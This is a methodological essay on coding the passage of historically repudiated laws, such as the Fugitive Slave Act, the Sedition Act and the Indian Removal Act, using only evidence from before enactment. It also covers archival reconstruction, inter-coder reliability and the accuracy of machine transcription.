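No later authority has condemned the banking law as unjust, so it can serve as a comparison law. A rule based only on the number of days a law took to pass would score it lower than Public Law 503, which is the wrong order. Adding the length of debate to the rule would hardly help.

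The two laws differ more in whether the people they burdened could vote than in how hastily they were passed. The banking law restricted banks, depositors and owners of gold, who included many of the voters on whom members of Congress depended. The other law burdened Japanese immigrants, who could not become citizens, and their American-born children, few of whom were old enough to vote.

One pair of laws cannot show that haste is irrelevant, and a banking law is not very similar to a criminal law about military zones. A larger test would need several hurried laws on each side. British examples are easy to find because an appendix to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) lists bills that governments had rushed through since 1974, most of which went through the House of Commons in one day. One possible comparison is the Companies (Beneficial Interests)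 Act 1983, which the government introduced because lawyers feared that some common practices broke the Companies Act of 1948.

### Reasons for haste and safeguards against it

The appendix sorts the bills by the government's reason for hurrying. The 1983 bill is grouped with others meant to correct errors or uncertainties in existing law. UK Parliament's *Constitution Committee sets out fast-track legislation proposals* (2009) lists other laws the committee examined, including anti-terrorism acts and the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which followed public alarm over attacks by dogs. A coder should record the reason given, because some reasons are easier to check than others. Lawyers can confirm an error in a statute by reading it, but public alarm is harder to assess because it may be out of proportion to the danger, and ministers may have encouraged it.

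The committee thought governments should use fast-track procedures only in exceptional circumstances, and proposed that ministers explain the need for speed in a statement to Parliament and in the explanatory notes published with the bill. According to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010), the government accepted this proposal. The committee's questions for ministers include whether existing law is already sufficient, whether people with an interest in the bill have had a chance to influence it, and whether it has an expiry date and, if not, why not. Baroness Laing, a committee member, complained in a later debate that the notes to one fast-tracked bill did not address two of the 14 questions.

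A coder can ask the same questions about a law of 1942, because the cut-off date limits only the facts that count towards the score. For Public Law 503, existing law was insufficient in the narrow sense that it set no penalty for disobeying the army's orders. The people affected had little influence, and the act had no expiry date. But a law should not lose marks because ministers didn't publish explanatory notes when no government did.

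The committee has also commented on particular bills while they were before Parliament, which gives a coder expert criticism from before the cut-off date. In 2009 it called a bill on MPs' expenses "cobbled together" and attributed it to a desire "simply to see something done", according to UK Parliament's *Committee criticise fast tracking of Parliamentary Standards Bill* (2009). WiredGov's *Fast-tracking of Brexit Bill should not set a precedent* (2017) reports that the committee's usual concerns were eased by the brevity and simplicity of the 2017 bill that let the government begin leaving the European Union. But brevity alone is a poor guide. Public Law 503 was a single sentence, and Taft complained about how much it left out.

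An expiry date may also fail to keep a law temporary. The Enabling Act of 1933 was due to lapse after four years, but Hitler's government renewed it. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham. The act was to lapse after six months unless renewed, but Parliament kept its main powers in force for more than 25 years through renewals and new acts. The coder has to ignore these later renewals but can record how easy the original text made them.

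### Excuse or pretext

Researchers could reasonably disagree about how an emergency should affect a law's score. Some might excuse a short debate because delay could lead to deaths. Others might want coders to be more suspicious, because a government can use public fear to pass a measure that would fail in calmer times.

Suppose a rule halves the score of any law passed within two weeks, and two such laws would each score 1 without that penalty. If a declared emergency cancels the penalty, the law passed in an emergency keeps its score of 1. If the emergency counts as a further defect and halves the score again, that law scores 0.25. The law passed without an emergency scores 0.5 either way, so it ranks below the emergency law in the first case and above it in the second. Either choice has the same effect on Public Law 503 and the Emergency Banking Act, so comparing emergency laws only with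 each other avoids much of the dispute.

The Supreme Court came close to the first view when it upheld the curfew that the army had imposed on Japanese Americans. Chief Justice Stone (1943), in *Hirabayashi v. United States Decision*, wrote that the responsible officials needed only a rational basis for the decision in the facts they knew, whether or not the judges would have made the same decision. That standard sensibly limits what a court should overrule in wartime, but it is too lenient for a discounting rule, which has to compare weak justifications with strong ones.

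A coder can instead check whether the government behaved as if the danger were real and whether the law was suited to it. *Personal Justice Denied* describes several relevant facts from before 19 March:

- Earl Warren, California's attorney general, told the House committee in February that he had no evidence of sabotage or espionage. He nevertheless supported the removal and presented maps of Japanese-owned land near bridges, airfields and power lines.
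- The army at first let Japanese Americans leave the coast and settle wherever they liked inland, where there were also dams, bridges and war factories. The commission thought this cast doubt on how seriously the War Department took the threat.
- Stimson told the army to exclude American citizens of Japanese descent, but to leave out people of Italian descent for the time being, including those who were not citizens.

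These facts suggest that prejudice shaped the policy, but they do not show that Congress used the war as a pretext. Members of the House committee had gone to the West Coast convinced that Japanese residents of Hawaii had helped the attackers. The Secretary of the Navy had said so in December, and because of military censorship in Hawaii, nobody could contradict him authoritatively. Legislators who sincerely believe a false official account have no real danger to excuse them, but they have not invented one either. A coder should therefore have a separate value for *misinformed* and assess the legislature and the executive separately.

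### Evidence that was secret at the time

Some officials had better information than Congress. On 26 January 1942 Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer in Los Angeles, reported that the danger from Japanese Americans had been exaggerated and that the authorities should judge them as individuals, not by race. In early February FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told the attorney general that the demand for mass removal came mainly from public and political pressure. Congress and the public did not have these documents when the bill passed.

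Both documents count as enactment-time evidence. Ringle also published his views anonymously in *Harper's Magazine* in October 1942, but a coder has to use the January report because the article appeared seven months after the act. Many of the government files that later helped overturn wartime convictions date from 1943 and 1944, when officials were defending the policy in court, so they cannot count toward the act's score, even though they reveal a lot about how the government behaved.

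Secret files can also support a government's case. Before the war, American codebreakers read messages in which Tokyo told its diplomats to recruit agents, including among second-generation Japanese Americans. The US government released the messages in the 1970s, and David Lowman, a former intelligence official, argued that they explained the decision to remove people from the coast. The commission replied that the messages did not change its conclusion. A coder who uses Ringle's report should record these messages too.

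In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an exclusion order "as of the time it was made", which is a kind of cut-off date. But officials, legislators and the public knew different things at that time, so a date alone cannot settle whose knowledge should count.

One solution is to give the law two scores. The first would measure how well legislators deliberated, using only what they could have learned by the day of the vote. The second would also use secret records from before that date. If the executive withheld strong evidence against its own case, the second score should fall, because legislators agreed to the law on a false basis.

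The second score is harder to compare between laws. Lawyers and investigators searched the files on Japanese Americans because so many people had come to see the removal as wrong. Few people have a reason to search as hard for secret objections to the Companies (Beneficial Interests) Act. Ringle's report predates the cut-off, but such documents were found partly because people later condemned the removal. A researcher should therefore compare the second scores only if somebody has searched the files on both laws equally thoroughly, and otherwise rely on the public record.

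## Enforcement evidence and the problem of timing

Records from before a vote cannot show how officials later applied the law. In September 1850, for example, nobody could know how many people the new Fugitive Slave Act would return to slavery. Arrests, trials and fines nearly always come after the cut-off date, so using them to score a law would be hindsight leakage. This excludes evidence that a discounting rule might otherwise use, since a law that officials ignored, or used only against their opponents, looks like a poor guide to what people valued.

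### Evidence available on the day of passage

Some evidence about enforcement exists by the time a law passes. If the law replaces an older one, a coder can find out how well officials enforced the old one. The new text sets penalties for disobedience and sometimes rewards for officials. It may create and fund new posts, or leave enforcement to people who are already busy. Legislators may predict in debate who will suffer under the bill, or that nobody will obey it.

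Coders should record these predictions without checking whether they came true. Correct and mistaken warnings are equally good evidence of what legislators had heard, but historians are more likely to quote the correct ones.

A discounting rule normally leaves aside a law's content, including its penalties and rewards. But penalties and rewards also show what the lawmakers expected. If a law orders bystanders to help enforce it, the lawmakers probably doubted that enough people would volunteer.

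### The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850

President Millard Fillmore signed the Fugitive Slave Act on 18 September 1850. It set up a federal system for returning people who had escaped from slavery to those who claimed to own them. Congress repealed it in 1864, and the House of Representatives apologised for slavery in 2008, so the Act can count as a repudiated law.

*After 1850* (Pinsker 2018) explains that the act strengthened a 1793 law that had largely stopped working. In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the Supreme Court held that states could not obstruct the return of fugitives but did not have to assist it. Massachusetts withdrew its help the next year, and several other northern states followed. Without help from state and local officials, owners could not get the law enforced. All of this was public by 1850, so a coder can use it as evidence that much of the North was unwilling to cooperate.

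Congress responded by giving the work to federal commissioners, part-time officials attached to the courts. Several provisions suggest how members of Congress expected enforcement to go.

| Provision | What a reader could expect in 1850 |
|---|---|
| A commissioner earned $10 for returning a person and $5 for a release | More returns than a neutral judge would order |
| No jury, and no testimony from the person claimed | Few successful defences, and danger to free Black people |
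| "All good citizens" had to help if called on | A shortage of volunteers |
| Up to $1,000 in fines and six months in prison for helping a fugitive | Organised help for fugitives |
| Marshals could hire as many guards as they thought necessary | Crowds and rescue attempts |

Extracts published by Hanover College show that anyone who helped a fugitive escape also owed the owner $1,000 in damages. *The Fugitive Slave* (Last Best Hope of Earth, 2016) quotes the historian David Potter, who noted that the act did not even guarantee a jury trial in the state from which the person had escaped.

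A commissioner who heard 20 claims would earn $200 by granting them all and $100 by refusing them all. The law's drafters said the higher fee covered the extra paperwork of a return, while critics called it a bribe. The text in *Ch. 4.3. Primary Source*, from a textbook on American legal history, gave officers who made arrests a flat $5 per person, so Congress knew how to write a fee that did not depend on the result. A coder can record that the commissioner's income depended on his decision without settling what Congress intended. Pinsker reports that abolitionists were denouncing the act's provisions before it passed. The coder should look in the *Congressional Globe* for arguments about the fee and use only those made by 18 September.

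Later figures fit some of these expectations. *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860* (Wingert, 2023) counts 135 people whom federal authorities arrested under the act in the decade after it passed. The authorities returned 107 of them (79 per cent) to slavery.

The figures do not show that the fee caused the high rate. The ban on testimony may have mattered more, and since pursuit could cost as much as a slave's market value, owners may have brought only their strongest claims. Commissioners also differed greatly, and four of them accounted for half of all returns. In Indianapolis, by contrast, commissioner William Sullivan gave John Freeman's lawyers nine weeks to prepare and then released Freeman, although the act did not provide for a trial.

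Free people were in danger too. In December 1850 a Philadelphia commissioner, Edward Ingraham, let Adam Gibson testify despite the ban on such testimony, but sent him to Maryland. The supposed owner there said Gibson was the wrong man.

None of these cases can count towards the act's score at passage. They only help to check whether a coder would have drawn sensible conclusions by reading the text as someone could have read it in 1850.

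### Scoring a law again after five years

Alternatively, the researcher can use a *moving cut-off*, scoring a law at passage and again after a fixed interval, say five years, based on enforcement up to the second date. For the Fugitive Slave Act, that date is 18 September 1855. Gibson's case would count but a case from 1858 would not, so the researcher would need dated cases instead of Wingert's total for the decade. An early source is the list of cases that the abolitionist Samuel May published in 1856.

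The second score can include facts that nobody could get from the text, such as the differences between Sullivan and his harsher colleagues. It can also help check the first score. If, across many statutes, one-sided fees usually led to one-sided decisions, a researcher would have reason to give such fees more weight when scoring a law at passage.

However, the score at passage measures how a law was made, while the later score, which uses the moving cut-off, also measures what officials and the public did with it. A legislature can fairly pass a law that officials then enforce cruelly, and those officials may answer to a different government from the one that passed it. The later score is also no use for a new statute. Reporting the two scores separately is therefore better than averaging them.

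Five years is also long enough for a law's repudiation to begin. The Sedition Act of July 1798 expired in March 1801, and the new president, Thomas Jefferson, pardoned people convicted under it. A second score in July 1803 would include those pardons, so the act would score lower because of the same later judgement that made it a repudiated law. To avoid this, the researcher can stop collecting evidence when a law expires or is repealed, and leave out pardons and other verdicts on the law itself. The researcher would then need to compare yearly rates instead of totals for laws that lasted different lengths of time. The researcher should also choose the interval before looking at any results, to avoid picking the one that best separates the repudiated laws from the comparison laws.

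### How many people were prosecuted under the Sedition Act?

A moving cut-off is only as reliable as the enforcement figures it uses, and these can change a great deal after a new archive search. The Sedition Act is a good example. Its second section made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, Congress or the president with intent to defame them. Its first section, which historians discuss less often, punished conspiracies to oppose the government's measures. Congress later repaid fines imposed under the act on the ground that the act was unconstitutional.

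When the Sedition Act passed, there were signs that it would be enforced selectively. Ragsdale (2005), in *The Sedition Act Trials*, reports that the governing Federalists acknowledged that it targeted printers who supported the opposition Republicans. The act's text, reprinted in Keyser's *Ch. 3.1. Primary Source* (2020), protected President John Adams but not his vice-president, Jefferson, who led the opposition. The act was due to expire on 3 March 1801, at the end of Adams's term. A coder should also record the provisions that were more generous to defendants, such as the right to argue that what they had published was true.

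Most historians have counted 14 people prosecuted under the act, plus three under judge-made common law. In *New Light on the Sedition Act of 1798*, Bird (2016) found many more. The figures below come from the abridgement of his article in Keyser's *Ch. 4.3. Prosecuting the Sedition Act, 3* (2020).

| Group | People prosecuted under the act |
|---|---|
| The usual list | 14 |
| Added by Bird for spoken or written words (section 2) | 17 |
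| Added by Bird for conspiracy (section 1) | 83 |
| **Total** | **114** |

Another part of the abridgement, Keyser's *Ch. 4.2. Prosecuting the Sedition Act, 2* (2020), gives 16 instead of 17 for the second group.

Bird found some of these people by reading documents that earlier historians had not. Timothy Pickering, the secretary of state, was in charge of enforcement, partly because the attorney general worked only part-time. His handwritten papers fill 69 rolls of microfilm. According to Keyser's *Ch. 4.1. Prosecuting the Sedition Act, 1* (2020), nobody writing about the act had gone through them thoroughly, and 18 letters about further cases, attempted indictments and orders to prosecute had gone uncited. Bird also used unpublished court records, which helped him identify a New Jersey defendant, previously known only as "Lespenard", as Lespenard Colie, who pleaded guilty to damning the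 president and paid a $40 fine.

Most of the increase comes from the 83 conspiracy defendants, who took part in the Fries Rebellion of 1799, a Pennsylvania tax protest in which armed men freed prisoners from a federal marshal. Historians already knew about the trials but had seldom counted them as Sedition Act cases. Bird did so because the indictments closely followed the wording of section 1. His total of 114 measures how often prosecutors used any part of the act. His total for how often the government punished criticism is 31, about double the usual figure.

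The usual figure was too low even by counts made before Bird's article. Ragsdale had counted at least 26 people prosecuted for what they published or said. Bird cites a report of 22 prosecutions that the *Aurora* published in 1799, while the act was still in force, though the paper's editor was one of the defendants.

Bird's count has since risen again. Schafer reports in *First Amendment News 277* that Bird's *Criminal Dissent* (2020) counts 51 prosecutions and 126 defendants. The increase may partly reflect a broader definition, since The New York Review of Books seems to include anticipated prosecutions in the 51. The count may still be incomplete. Bird notes that federal court records for western Pennsylvania are sketchy. For one court session, the case files are missing and the minutes record only the opening and closing, although the court sat for more than a day.

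Further research can lower a count. Working from microfilm in the 1960s, the historian Stanley Campbell found 191 people in federal hearings under the Fugitive Slave Act, which Wingert reduced to 135. By searching digitised newspapers for owners' surnames, Wingert found that Campbell had counted some cases twice because newspapers described them differently. Campbell had also included some state cases and kidnappings. As Pinsker points out, Campbell's often-quoted total of 332 includes people whom slave catchers seized without any hearing, so it is not a count of cases under the act.

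The share of people returned hardly changed between the two studies, from 82 to 79 per cent. A coder relying on an old count can sometimes trust the percentage more than the total. But the percentage is reliable only if errors affected returns and releases about equally, and newspapers might report a dramatic release more widely than a routine return.

### What a low figure can mean

Very few of the people who escaped were returned under the Fugitive Slave Act. Wingert cites an estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 escapes a year, so 107 returns in a decade is about 1 per cent at most. Georgia's declaration of secession called the federal law on fugitives "a dead letter". The low number of returns is compatible with two conflicting accounts of how officials enforced the act. Campbell thought that commissioners had enforced it faithfully and, as Wingert describes his argument, that it failed because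 slavery was dying out in the Western world and northern opinion had turned against it. Wingert argues that many commissioners gave way to local opposition and allowed long hearings, which made pursuit too expensive for most owners.

The official count also leaves out people whom owners seized themselves. Pinsker writes that most owners preferred to do this rather than go to a commissioner, so a low count of hearings does not show that Black people in the North were safe.

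Prosecutions can also be rare because people obey. Few people faced charges under Public Law 503, for example, because nearly everyone the army ordered off the West Coast complied. The law still did serious harm, so a low number of prosecutions is not a reliable sign that a law was harmless.

Under the Sedition Act, a few prosecutions could threaten many people, because an arrest could close a newspaper for months and other editors could see the risk. All the defendants Ragsdale counted opposed the administration. But he also found that the number of Republican newspapers grew sharply while the act was in force, so the threat did not silence the opposition press as a whole. Some editors may still have softened what they printed, and counts of prosecutions or newspapers would not show it.

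The files may also be lost. A coder who finds no prosecutions should enter zero only if the court's records survive well enough to show that there were none.

Many legislatures never expected full enforcement. No government that sets a speed limit plans to catch every speeding driver. Britain's Factory Act of 1833, which limited children's working hours in textile mills, provided for four inspectors to cover about 3,000 mills. Parliament must have expected them to miss most offences and to rely on occasional fines to deter other mill owners. Enforcement of the Fugitive Slave Act depended on slave owners making claims, so it too could never have reached everyone who escaped.

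Comparing enforcement with what the law provided for is more useful than comparing it with every possible offence. A coder can record the number of officers, their budget and who had to start a case, all as of the law's passage. If the cut-off later moves forward and the added records contain far fewer cases than those officers could have handled, disuse becomes a more likely explanation, though the coder still has to rule out obedience.

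Partial enforcement also means somebody has to choose whom to pursue, and when a law passes, a coder can often tell who will make that choice. In 1798 it belonged to Pickering and federal attorneys whom the president appointed, so the people the newspapers criticized would decide which newspapers to prosecute.

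## Rebuilding the record of one law from archives

The Indian Removal Act of 1830 let the president offer Native American tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their homelands in the east. Thousands died on the journeys west that followed. The act is a good case for trying out the evidence described so far, because both chambers recorded votes, opponents made long speeches, and many of the people affected signed petitions. In 2009 Congress apologised to Native peoples for past violence and mistreatment. The apology did not name the act, but removal is an obvious example of what it covered, so the act can reasonably count as a repudiated law.

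A coder enters the evidence as one row of a dataset, with a field for each kind of fact. Each value needs a source, a date, a judgement about what it means and a level of confidence. The cut-off date is 28 May 1830, when President Andrew Jackson signed the bill.

### Finding the right bill and the right vote

The coder first has to establish which text Congress enacted. Committees in both chambers produced Indian removal bills within two days of each other in February 1830. Jenkins and Gray (2023) explain in *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act* that the House set aside its own bill, H.R. 287, and took up the Senate's bill, S. 102. But Voteview, an online database of congressional votes, attaches the statute's citation to H.R. 287 in its entry *21st Congress > House > Vote 26*. A coder who matched laws to votes by citation alone could collect votes on the wrong bill.

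The bill's text also changed in Congress. DocsTeach's *Bill S. 102 Proposing the Indian Removal Act* reproduces the manuscript dated 26 April from the House's records. Senators had already changed how officials would value tribal property, and the House amended the bill further in May. The coder needs each version because a speech in April may attack a clause that members later changed.

Sources disagree about the House vote. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indian Removal Act* gives it as 101 to 97, while Jenkins and Gray, citing the House Journal, give 102 to 97. A report in the Cherokee Phoenix, the Cherokee Nation's newspaper, on 19 June 1830 explains the difference. On 26 May the House voted 101 to 97 to hold the final vote at once, and then passed the bill by 102 to 97. Jenkins and Gray's statistical analysis of the final vote covers 198 members, although 199 voted. One member's data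 may be missing, or their dataset may contain the 101 to 97 procedural vote instead.

The Senate's vote of 28 to 19 on 24 April was on whether to give the bill its third reading, the last stage before passage. The Cherokee Phoenix reports that the Senate then adjourned, so formal passage presumably came at the next sitting. The vote is still the best measure of support in the Senate, but the record should state that it was on the third reading.

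The newspaper's list of the 28 senators in favour has only 27 names. A senator called King appears on neither side, though he voted with the bill's supporters in May. Jenkins and Gray report that only one senator, Samuel Smith of Maryland, did not vote, so King is almost certainly the missing name. The Senate Journal should show how he voted.

Official journals also contain mistakes. In January 1849 the House Journal reported that a bill had passed but gave the vote as 89 in favour and 91 against, while the *Congressional Globe* gave it as 91 to 89 in favour. According to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Report of Legislative Proceedings regarding the Accuracy of Votes, 6 January 1849*, both publications corrected the result to 89–90 two days later. A coder should therefore also check the Journal for the following days for corrections.

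### Who could vote in 1830

Most adult white men could vote in the 1828 and 1829 elections for this House. State legislatures chose the senators. A rough calculation from the 1830 census suggests that white men were about 40 per cent of American adults, so at most about 40 per cent of adults could vote. The census began on 1 June, four days after the cut-off date, but the coder can still use it because nearly all the adults it counted were already adults in May.

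The Constitution also counted three-fifths of enslaved people when apportioning House seats, which gave the slave states roughly 20 more seats than they would have had based on their free populations alone. Jenkins and Gray found that members from slave states were more likely to support removal. Since the bill passed by five votes, those extra seats may have decided the result. The coder should record the three-fifths rule separately from the franchise, because it concerns how much each vote counted.

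Almost no members of the eastern tribes were US citizens or could vote for Congress, so the affected-group franchise was close to zero. Under the Cherokee Nation's 1827 constitution, free men aged 18 or over could vote for its legislature, except men of African descent. Those elections gave Cherokee voters no influence over Congress, but they help a coder judge how far the Cherokee government could represent its people.

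### Speeches and petitions against the bill

At least eight members of Congress spoke against the bill. In the Senate, Theodore Frelinghuysen of New Jersey spoke for six hours over three days about the tribes' right to their land and the treaties that protected it. Peleg Sprague of Maine doubted that Jackson's officials would negotiate in good faith, and William Storrs of Connecticut told the House that removal would not really be voluntary.

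On 19 May, Everett asked House members to imagine telling their own constituents that they must go to a distant desert "for eight dollars a head, by contract" (*Speech of Mr. Everett of Massachusetts*). The text comes from a pamphlet printed in Boston later that year. Everett could have revised it, so a coder should compare it with the *Register of Debates*, which reported on Congress at the time. The count of eight is a minimum because the *Register* did not report every speech in full. It includes John Test, who opposed the bill at some length, according to the *Cherokee Phoenix*.

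The Cherokee petitioned the House early. The library catalogue entry for *Memorials of the Cherokee Indians* (Lowrey and Ross) lists petitions signed by the nation's representatives and 3,085 other people. The House tabled them on 15 February 1830 and a month later sent them to the committee that was to consider H.R. 287. According to the University of Central Florida's *The Cherokee Memorials*, the Cherokee Council wrote its own petition and submitted twelve more by Cherokee citizens. A Cherokee delegation sent another, reprinted in Teach US History's *Memorial of a Delegation of the Cherokee Nation of Indians*. The House heard and tabled it on 10 May, 16 days before the final vote.

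The number of signatures is large for so small a nation. A Cherokee census of 1825 counted 13,563 citizens. If half were adults, the signatures equal about 45 per cent of the adult population, while those on the great petition of 1871 equal less than 3 per cent of British women. The true Cherokee share could be lower, because the census was five years old and some signers may have been children. The coder would have to examine the manuscript to estimate how many signers were women.

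White women in the North also petitioned, although they could not vote. Catharine Beecher, a teacher and writer, launched their campaign in 1829 with the *Circular Addressed to Benevolent Ladies of the United States*, which Teaching American History reprints. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Petitioning Congress* shows one of the resulting petitions, from the women of Steubenville, Ohio, in 1830. Almost 1,500 women from seven northern states signed such petitions, by a common estimate, but it covers two years, so some may have signed after the bill passed. *A Most Sacred Duty* describes a second wave of women's petitions in 1838, which the coder must leave out.

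*Circular Reasoning* (2009) places Cherokee women's protests before this campaign. In 1817 and 1818, they petitioned their own National Council against giving up land. These petitions do not belong in a count of those sent to Congress, but a dataset with no field for them would omit some of the earliest objections from the people affected.

Jenkins and Gray mapped the petitions listed in the House Journal before the vote. Most came from northern districts, though a few districts in Delaware, Maryland and Virginia sent one each. Members who presented more petitions were less likely to vote for the bill, but the link disappeared once Jenkins and Gray controlled for party, slavery and support for Jackson. The petitions may therefore partly measure how well Jackson's opponents had organised in a district.

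A coder also has to check when vivid descriptions of the campaign were written. History Cooperative quotes Martin Van Buren, Jackson's secretary of state, who wrote that hardly any public measure had ever met more persistent opposition, but he was writing over twenty years later. The coder can use a newspaper correspondent's report from March 1830, quoted in the same article, that pamphlets on the question covered members' tables.

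### Procedure and money

Congress did not rush the act. The bill took 93 days from committee to final passage, including 18 days as the Senate's main business. The House debated it for more than a week, once until 10:30 at night.

The House's use of the *previous question*, a motion to end debate and vote at once, is more troubling. Joseph Hemphill of Pennsylvania wanted to replace the bill with a plan for three commissioners to ask the tribes whether they were willing to move. He argued that Americans "have not as yet had an opportunity to reflect upon it". The bill's supporters used the previous question to set his plan aside without a vote. The vote on that motion was tied 98 to 98, and Speaker Andrew Stevenson broke the tie in their favour. He broke two more ties the same way over the next day.

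Party leaders also put pressure on wavering members. Jenkins and Gray quote *Niles' Weekly Register*, whose editor heard Dixon Lewis of Alabama call members of Jackson's party "traitors" if they did not support the bill. The issue was published on 5 June, after the cut-off date, but the coder can use it because the editor heard the remark before the cut-off.

The act provided $500,000 for removal, while Hemphill's plan would have provided $30,000 for the inquiry. Voteview's *21st Congress > House > Vote 268* dates the larger sum to 5 May 1830, apparently a misprint for 28 May. The coder should enter the amount but ignore that it proved too small, because nobody could know that until the removals began.

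| Field | Value | Source and date | Coder's judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | S. 102 as amended | Statutes at Large, 28 May 1830 | Burden falls on the eastern tribes | High |
| Senate vote | 28–19, on third reading | Senate Journal, 24 April, cited by Jenkins and Gray | 60% of votes cast; 4 of 23 opposition senators in favour | High |
| House vote | 102–97, on passage | House Journal, 26 May, cited by Jenkins and Gray | 51% of votes cast | High |
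| National franchise | At most about 40% of adults | Estimate from the 1830 census | Excludes women and nearly all Black adults | Medium |
| Affected-group franchise | Close to zero | Citizenship and voting rules, 1830 | Members risked no tribal votes | High |
| Speeches against | At least eight speakers | *Register of Debates*, April–May; Cherokee Phoenix | Sustained opposition, with warnings of coercion | Medium |
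| Cherokee petitions | 3,085 signatures, plus later petition | Lowrey and Ross, 15 February; Teach US History, 10 May | Broad opposition | High for the total, low for the share of adults |
| Women's petitions | Present, total unknown | U.S. House of Representatives, 1830 | Opposition from people without a vote | Low |
| Procedure | 93 days; three tie-breaking votes | Journals, 22 February–26 May | Unhurried, but no vote on the main alternative | High |
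| Money | $500,000 | *Register of Debates*, 24 April | Congress meant removal to begin soon | High |

Some facts are probably beyond recovery. On 25 May officials counted 96 members on each side of a motion to end debate, but took no names. In the roll call that followed, 197 members voted, so at least a few had sat out the count. Nobody can now say who they were, or how many members gave way to pressure in private. The coder should mark such values *not recoverable*, but should mark petitions from the Choctaw, Creek and other tribes *not yet searched* until somebody has looked for them.

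### From manuscript to coded value

The order of work is the same for any law. The researcher identifies the enacted text and its earlier versions, links the bill to its votes and debates, searches manuscript collections, transcribes what they contain, and has two people code it. Most petitions never appeared in print, but the manuscript search still starts with the printed journals. According to the National Archives' *Researching Public Sentiment through Petitions to Congress*, finding a petition requires the chamber, the committee that received it, and the Congress or date, all of which the journals normally give. Clerks may have filed petitions on a contentious subject under several committees, so the researcher usually has to check more than one folder.

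Two coders should then fill in every field separately, without seeing each other's answers. The percentage on which they agree is a poor measure of reliability, because coders can agree by chance. Suppose they read the debates on 50 laws and record whether anyone complained of haste. They both answer yes for 15 laws and no for 25, and disagree about 10, five in each direction. They agree on 80 per cent of the laws. But each answered yes 40 per cent of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 52 per cent:

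0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the coders' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

If each coder had found only one complaint, each in a different law, they would have agreed on 96 per cent of the laws, but kappa would have been about zero. The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a related measure called alpha, recommended relying on data that scored at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data that scored between 0.667 and 0.80. A result of 0.58 would mean that the coding instructions need rewriting. No published agreement figures are known for fields like those in the table.

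The dataset should keep both coders' original answers as well as the agreed one. It should also keep the passage each coder relied on, with its page reference and an image of the page, so that another researcher can challenge a single value without repeating the whole search.

### Records that never existed or no longer exist

The Indian Removal Act is unusually well documented. The US Senate first opened its debates to the public in December 1795, and for laws passed before then, its journal records motions and votes but no speeches. Senator William Maclay's diary covers part of the debate in the Senate's first two years, but he disliked many of his colleagues, and the diary reflects his viewpoint. The Senate continued to debate treaties, including the removal treaties of the 1830s, behind closed doors until 1929.

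In August 1814 British troops burned the Capitol. Clerks carted away some of the House's papers, but many committee records burned. A Senate clerk saved most of the Senate's papers. A coder studying a law of 1805 may therefore find petitions to the Senate but not those to the House. The printed journals survive because copies existed elsewhere. The fire of 1834 also destroyed most House of Commons papers, but the Commons' journals survived, as did the House of Lords' records, which were in a separate tower.

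Colonial and US state records are usually less complete. Many colonial journals contain little more than motions and results, and some are lost. Governors sent copies of laws and journals to London, so an archive there may hold the only surviving text. Few US states published full debates in the nineteenth century, but many state constitutions came to require a roll call on the final passage of every bill. A coder may therefore find how every member voted on a state law but no speeches.

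A coder should use separate codes for records that nobody made, such as a transcript of a speech, and records that were destroyed, because only a destroyed record can have surviving copies. A lost petition, for example, may survive as a newspaper reprint or in a petitioner's own papers.

### Searching a century of laws by machine

Machines can help with the first step, finding the laws to study. In 1950 the scholar and activist Pauli Murray published a 746-page compilation of state laws on race, which AAIHS's *‘On the Books’* describes as covering both segregation laws and laws that protected civil rights. The University of North Carolina's On the Books project has since used software to look for Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation and discrimination, in all the session laws that North Carolina passed between 1866 and 1967. (Session laws are the statutes of each legislative session,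 printed in order of passage.)

On the Books' *Project Outcomes* describes how the team identified Jim Crow laws in scanned volumes. They used optical character recognition, which turns pictures of pages into text, and then split the text into chapters and sections so that machine-learning software could classify each law separately. Experts labelled a sample of laws as "Jim Crow" or "Not Jim Crow" to train the software. A lawyer then reviewed every law that the software classified as Jim Crow.

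The project found 1,939 likely Jim Crow laws. The lawyer rejected 19 per cent of the software's choices, often because words such as "white" or "colored" appeared in another context. This rejection rate does not measure how many Jim Crow laws the software missed. The team considers the list incomplete because the software could detect only explicit language, so it would probably miss a voting rule like Mississippi's from 1890, which excluded Black voters without mentioning race.

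Splitting the text into chapters and sections was difficult, and the team initially found 27,327 errors in where they began. The OCR read 83.76 per cent of words correctly and did worst on tables and numbers, especially 3s and 8s. Such errors matter little to a researcher searching for a word that appears ten times in a law, but they could easily corrupt a vote count or date.

In 2022 infoDOCKET's *University of South Carolina and the University of Virginia to Be Partners* announced that the project would extend to South Carolina and Virginia. The project's output is useful for finding laws that may have been repudiated. Scoring how those laws passed would also require journals, petitions and debates, which session laws do not include.

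### How accurately models read old documents

Researchers now also use language models that can read images. The usual measure of their accuracy is the *character error rate*. It counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) needed to turn the model's text into the correct text, and divides them by the number of characters in the correct text (N):

(S + D + I) / N

The *word error rate* does the same for words.

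The accuracy of automated transcription varies widely with the documents, so a researcher cannot assume that an error rate from one archive will hold in another. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found character error rates of 5 to 7 per cent on English manuscripts of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. *CHURRO* (2025) tested systems on handwriting in 21 language groups and scored how closely their text matched the original, with 100 as a perfect match. A combination of Microsoft's Azure OCR and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.9 on English and averaged 40.4 overall. Some systems mishandled pages with several columns, and one transcription began halfway down the left-hand column.

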